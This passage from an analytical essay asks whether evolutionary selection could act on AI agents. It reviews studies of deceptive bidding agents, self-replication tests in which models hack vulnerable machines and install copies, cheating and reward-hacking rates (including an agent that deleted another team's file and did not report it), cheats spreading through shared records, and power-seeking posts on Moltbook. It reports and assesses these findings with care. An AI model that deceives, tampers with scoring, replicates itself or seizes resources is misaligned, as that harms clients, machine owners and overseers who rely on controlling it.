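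Even under the honest guidance, Gemini and another model, Kimi, made more than five deceptive claims per session, compared with fewer than four when they had reflected freely. Ying and colleagues describe this as extra rhetorical effort, but by their own definition the measure counts deceptive claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a truthful bidder would do.

Deceptive strategies transferred better than honest ones. Gemini and Qwen won every contract in nine new scenarios after learning from one scenario with guidance towards deception. Qwen won about two thirds after guidance towards honesty. An agent can exaggerate about nearly any job, but an honest bid has to fit the particular client's needs and the bidder's abilities. If someone copied winning prompts from one job to another, selection might favour the deceptive ones simply because they transfer better.

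Ying and colleagues go further and call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced that term for a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once nearly everyone uses it. Testing for stability would require a population of deceivers, a few honest bidders, and a rule for copying agents according to their results, and this experiment had none of these. The client also never learned from hiring a liar, which removes the main reason honesty might do better.

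The agents deceived knowingly, unlike the silent calculators, which weren't trying to cheat anyone. After reflecting without guidance, Gemini explicitly chose deception in 80% of turns. The agents recognised all their falsehoods when the experimenters asked, but after guidance towards deception, Gemini and Qwen failed to acknowledge about three in ten. The deception harmed the client and sometimes a better bidder, so a winning prompt would become a parasite if people copied it because it won. None of the agents tried to gain control over anything beyond the contract.

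How much such changes affect a population depends on how long they last. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that builds its own tools tends to keep the useful ones, even if they are dangerous, and can pass them on to later versions. They deliberately introduced 40 harmful changes into Hermes, an open-source agent framework, and all 40 persisted. This is strong evidence that agents can inherit harmful traits, but it doesn't show how often such traits arise without an attacker or whether agents that have them leave more copies.

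## How far today's AI agents meet the conditions

People start nearly every AI agent now in use and pay for the computers it runs on. Selection could work without people only if agents copied themselves, kept the copies running, and passed on whatever made some spread faster than others. Selection by people requires less because people do the copying, but the agents must still differ in ways that affect which ones people keep.

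### Copying without human help

An agent that wants to copy itself has to obtain its model's weights, find a computer powerful enough to run them, install them there, and keep its access once somebody notices. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these steps separately in RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers 11 of them. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on these less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded over 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there.

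Scoring each step separately can make the whole job look easier than it is. An agent that succeeded at each of four steps 60% of the time would complete all four only 13% of the time if it couldn't retry failed steps.

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the steps together. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of a model there. The table leaves out runs in which the agent refused:

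| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 2026 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. A Claude agent that succeeded would therefore have produced more Qwen agents but no copies of itself. Only the open-weight models reproduced themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more computers in 2 hours 41 minutes without human help.

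A lineage grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one further copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs more than three attempts to reach that average, and each failure gives defenders another chance to notice it. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs against the first computer, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. If it had only one attempt at each, it would get through all three about one time in a thousand.

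That larger model also refused in 77 of 124 runs, GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82, and Opus 4.6 in 4 of 40. Refusal is an obstacle today, but uncontrolled selection would quickly remove it, because agents that refuse to copy themselves leave no copies.

The target computers each had one easy weakness and no defences. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look much less alarming elsewhere. Hintze (2026) argues in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that current large models need so much computing power that people would easily detect any attempt to spread secretly, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

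Smaller models could hide more easily. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report published by KSL, adds that these tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

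Such a replicator might take days to double, which is slow for malware, but shutting down one data centre would not stop it. If it doubled every three days, it would spread from one device to a million in two months, provided it found enough vulnerable devices and nobody removed it.

An agent may be able to copy itself without being inclined to. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate under operational pressure, and another in which some models tried to copy their weights after learning that they would be replaced. These findings don't contradict AISI's, because the experimenters had given the models both a reason and an opportunity to copy themselves. A person can also instruct an agent to replicate. Palisade's agents copied themselves because their prompt told them to,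 and each copy in the three-computer run inherited the same prompt.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rates the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies it assessed point in opposite directions. It covers systems only up to mid-2025. The later tests strengthen the case that models can copy themselves, but they don't show that a copy would survive on the open internet. Nobody should release a self-copying agent to find out how long it lasts, and the paper suggests that responsible researchers may never be able to collect realistic evidence on the most dangerous abilities.

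Developers give replication less weight in their policies than they used to. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has removed it from the list of abilities that trigger its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases.

### Who pays for the computing power?

A copy of Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single data-centre processor. If that processor rents for $2 an hour, the copy has to earn $48 a day, or somebody has to cover the difference.

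There seems to be no well-documented case of an agent that earns its own money, pays for its own computing power, and would keep running if its operator lost interest. Two well-known experiments come closest. In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude agent run a small shop in its office. The agent sold some goods below cost, and the shop lost money in the first phase of the experiment. In 2024, an AI account called Truth Terminal acquired cryptocurrency worth over a million dollars after admirers sent it coins, but its creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the account. This case shows that an agent can attract money without doing useful work, but it doesn't show that an agent can operate without a person.

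The practical obstacles are shrinking. AISI's replication tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. Models did comparatively well at obtaining money and computing power in these simplified settings. AISI also examined over 1,000 tools that connect agents to financial services and found that, during the first half of 2025, a growing share of new tools let agents carry out transactions rather than only read data. An agent with such a tool can pay a bill, but usually from an account that a person can close.

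A parasite doesn't have to pay for computing power. Clark, in *Import AI 467*, describes a research prototype of a computer virus that runs its AI model on the machines it infects. The tests suggest that agents are closer to being able to steal computing power than to earning it, so the first agents to survive without a human sponsor may well be parasites. An agent running on stolen machines is in a precarious position, though, because their owners have every reason to remove it, whereas a cloud company has no reason to shut down an agent that pays its bills.

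Agents needn't hold their own money to reach the Malthusian condition, since their owners can shut down any that earn less than they cost.

### A few models, many agents

Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, which limits how many kinds of model can compete. These companies tend to reuse methods that worked before, and other developers often imitate their models or train on their outputs. So the first AI powerful enough to escape human control would probably be closely related to today's leading models. Its goals would come from its training rather than from long competition among many different designs. Weaker models might be more varied, but they would have little chance of taking control while stronger ones existed.

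This is a good argument about weights and about which AI might come to hold most of the world's resources. It is much weaker when applied to parasites, because a parasite can survive without defeating the most capable system. Computer viruses, for example, have lasted for decades alongside far more sophisticated software.

The argument also leaves out most of what people can change about an agent. AISI cites estimates that open-source models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025, and anyone with suitable hardware can retrain a downloaded model. Prompts, tools and memories vary even more. In Pilgrim's market for short answers, accuracy fell by almost three quarters even though every agent had identical weights.

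Having few models may even help a parasite. A malicious instruction that works on one copy of a model will probably work on millions of others, much as a disease spreads easily through a field of identical crops.

Hintze also objects that large models can't evolve if they reproduce only by copying their weights, because copying a file is exact. In Hintze's experiments, tiny language models reproduced by training their offspring from scratch, and copying errors produced inherited variation that selection could act on. In three generations of one lineage, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal. A second version contained some text that didn't affect whether it worked, and mutations in that text passed to later generations.

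The method doesn't extend easily to useful models. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pretrained language models, train its own successor. This took billions of tokens and days of processor time, and the successor acquired only part of its parent's knowledge. Selection also favours accurate copying, and some of Hintze's populations stopped mutating completely. Hintze concludes that lineages of large models competing for computing power and energy are still far off.

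That seems right for weights, but prompts and memories can still evolve around an exact copy. Exact copying limits this evolution, because a new prompt can make a model greedier or more careful but can't give it abilities that its weights don't support. Hintze identifies one way around this limit, in which a model copies its weights and then retrains the copy on text that it has inherited and altered. To Hintze's knowledge, nobody has tested a lineage that does this.

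### How much agents differ

Models already differ enormously in at least one trait that matters here. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, with repeated runs of each. These are some of the results:

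| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Google DeepMind's three models span almost the whole range in the table, so models can vary widely even when few developers make them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. People can copy and alter these models without the developer's permission.

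Gray Swan measured how much each model cheats, but the Price equation also requires knowing whether companies run more copies of the models that cheat more. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell agents on a very large scale, so honesty is at least compatible with commercial success. But this isn't good evidence that customers select for honesty, because the same models may sell well for their ability.

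### Traits that spread without copying

Cheating can also pass between agents that aren't related. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. The share was 94% among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

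Rejecting the cheat offered little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating also carried over to other work. When given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had seen only an empty record before. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

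This is horizontal transmission rather than selection, because no agent left more copies than another. But it makes selection harder to control. Even if a company deleted every agent that cheated, the next team could still pick up the cheat from shared records. The obvious remedy is to remove rejected work from those records too.

### Power-seeking posts on Moltbook

Vaid's agents worked in experiments, whereas Moltbook, a Reddit-like network that opened in January 2026, gave thousands of AI agents a public place to post, comment and vote. PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* reports that 65 agents, about half a percent of the total, wrote power-seeking posts and received 64% of all upvotes.

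PropensityLabs had Google's Gemini judge whether each of the 1,000 most upvoted posts was an attempt to gain power on Moltbook itself, for example by avoiding moderation or gaining control of a forum. Gemini flagged 93. More than half of the flagged posts proposed changing Moltbook's rules or structure in ways that would give agents more authority. One account, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts.

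This method can't support the headline. PropensityLabs chose only popular posts, so their authors were bound to have many upvotes, whatever the posts were about. It also couldn't count the power-seeking posts that nobody liked.

A fairer comparison is within the 1,000 posts, where those that Gemini flagged got about 1.5 times as many upvotes as the others. If that figure compares averages, the flagged posts received about 13% of the upvotes in the sample, and therefore at most that share of upvotes on the platform. Most of the 64% must then have gone to other posts by the same authors.

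People may have written some of the posts. In February 2026 the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site had no way to verify that an AI ran an account. PropensityLabs didn't check who had written the 93 posts, so its figures don't show how many came from people. An AI agent might also write about seizing power because its owner asked for a dramatic character, or because it had learned from human forums that provocative posts attract replies.

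Upvotes aren't copies either, but they would matter for selection if owners copied the prompts of popular agents or if other agents adopted their behaviour. PropensityLabs looked for signs that other agents were adopting the behaviour and found none in the first few days of data. Vaid's results were very different, perhaps because copying a cheat helped Vaid's agents finish a task, while an agent on Moltbook gained little by imitating Senator_Tommy.

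### Personas that users pass on

In a September 2025 LessWrong post, the writer Adele Lopez described a case that looks more like reproduction. Since that spring, some people who had long conversations with ChatGPT, mostly the GPT-4o model, had encountered personas that claimed to be conscious and talked about spirals and awakening. Some users then posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez called these personas parasitic because they seemed to spread through their users' efforts, sometimes harming those users.

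This resembles the earlier example of a companion chatbot that persuades its user to recreate it elsewhere. The persona is the replicator, the seed carries it, and the user is the host. A user who neglects work or friends to spread the persona is clearly worse off, but another may just enjoy the hobby, in which case the persona is closer to harmless.

However, the personas could be similar for a simpler reason. If GPT-4o tended to drift towards mystical themes in long, intimate conversations, thousands of users would have met much the same character without any seed. The similarity would then come from shared weights, not from one persona descending from another. Many users were also looking for signs of consciousness, and a sycophantic model will supply them.

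Showing selection would require tracking particular seeds. The case would be strong if small changes to a seed reappeared in the personas that grew from it, and the versions that urged users to post more became more common. Testing the seeds on unrelated models would also help, because GPT-4o's own tendencies couldn't explain the results there. Public posts are a poor sample for estimating how common such personas are, because they leave out personas that don't encourage posting, but encouragement to post is the trait that selection would favour.

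### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o's popularity also affected how long OpenAI kept it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many because they felt attached to the model, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

Hendrycks argues that agents can gain fitness by becoming hard to switch off. In this case, people's attachment to a model seems to have kept it in use about six months longer than its developer had planned. AISI's research suggests such attachment can be strong. During an outage of the companion service Character.AI, posts in a Reddit community for its users rose to more than 30 times their usual rate, and many described anxiety, restlessness or disturbed sleep.

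But people also protest when a company discontinues a good product. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others found GPT-5 cold or less reliable in its first days. For users who missed GPT-4o because it was useful, it had been a mutualist. The campaign doesn't show that GPT-4o sought to survive, or that it encouraged attachment in order to survive. OpenAI could still retire it, so the case is better evidence that users can influence which models survive than that a model can escape selection.

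A trait can also outlast the model that made it popular. Soon after the protests, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in response to complaints. This may have been a real improvement, but users' approval can favour traits that are bad for them, whether or not users count as breeders. Users in early tests of an earlier GPT-4o update had seemed to like it, but OpenAI found that it made the model flatter people excessively and withdrew it in April 2025.

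### Where each condition stands

| Condition | State in late 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents copy themselves without help | Open-weight models do so in tests against easy targets; nobody has shown that the copies would last outside them | Small models that complete every step against defended machines |
| Agents secure computing power | People pay for almost all agents; a research prototype runs on machines it infects | An agent that keeps running on earned or stolen resources after its operator stops supporting it |
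| Agents vary | Few companies train leading models, but cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, and prompts vary much more | Cheap retraining that lets agents alter copies of their own weights |
| Traits persist and pass on | Prompts and memories pass to copies; cheating also spreads through shared records | Longer-lasting memories that agents share widely, or routine removal of harmful records |
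| People's choices favour harmful traits | Users have rewarded flattery and attachment; nobody has measured whether selfish agents get more copies overall | Lineage records that link agents' traits to how often people copy them |
| Selection runs without people | No documented population of AI agents meets this condition | Self-copying agents that vary, find resources and multiply faster than people remove them |
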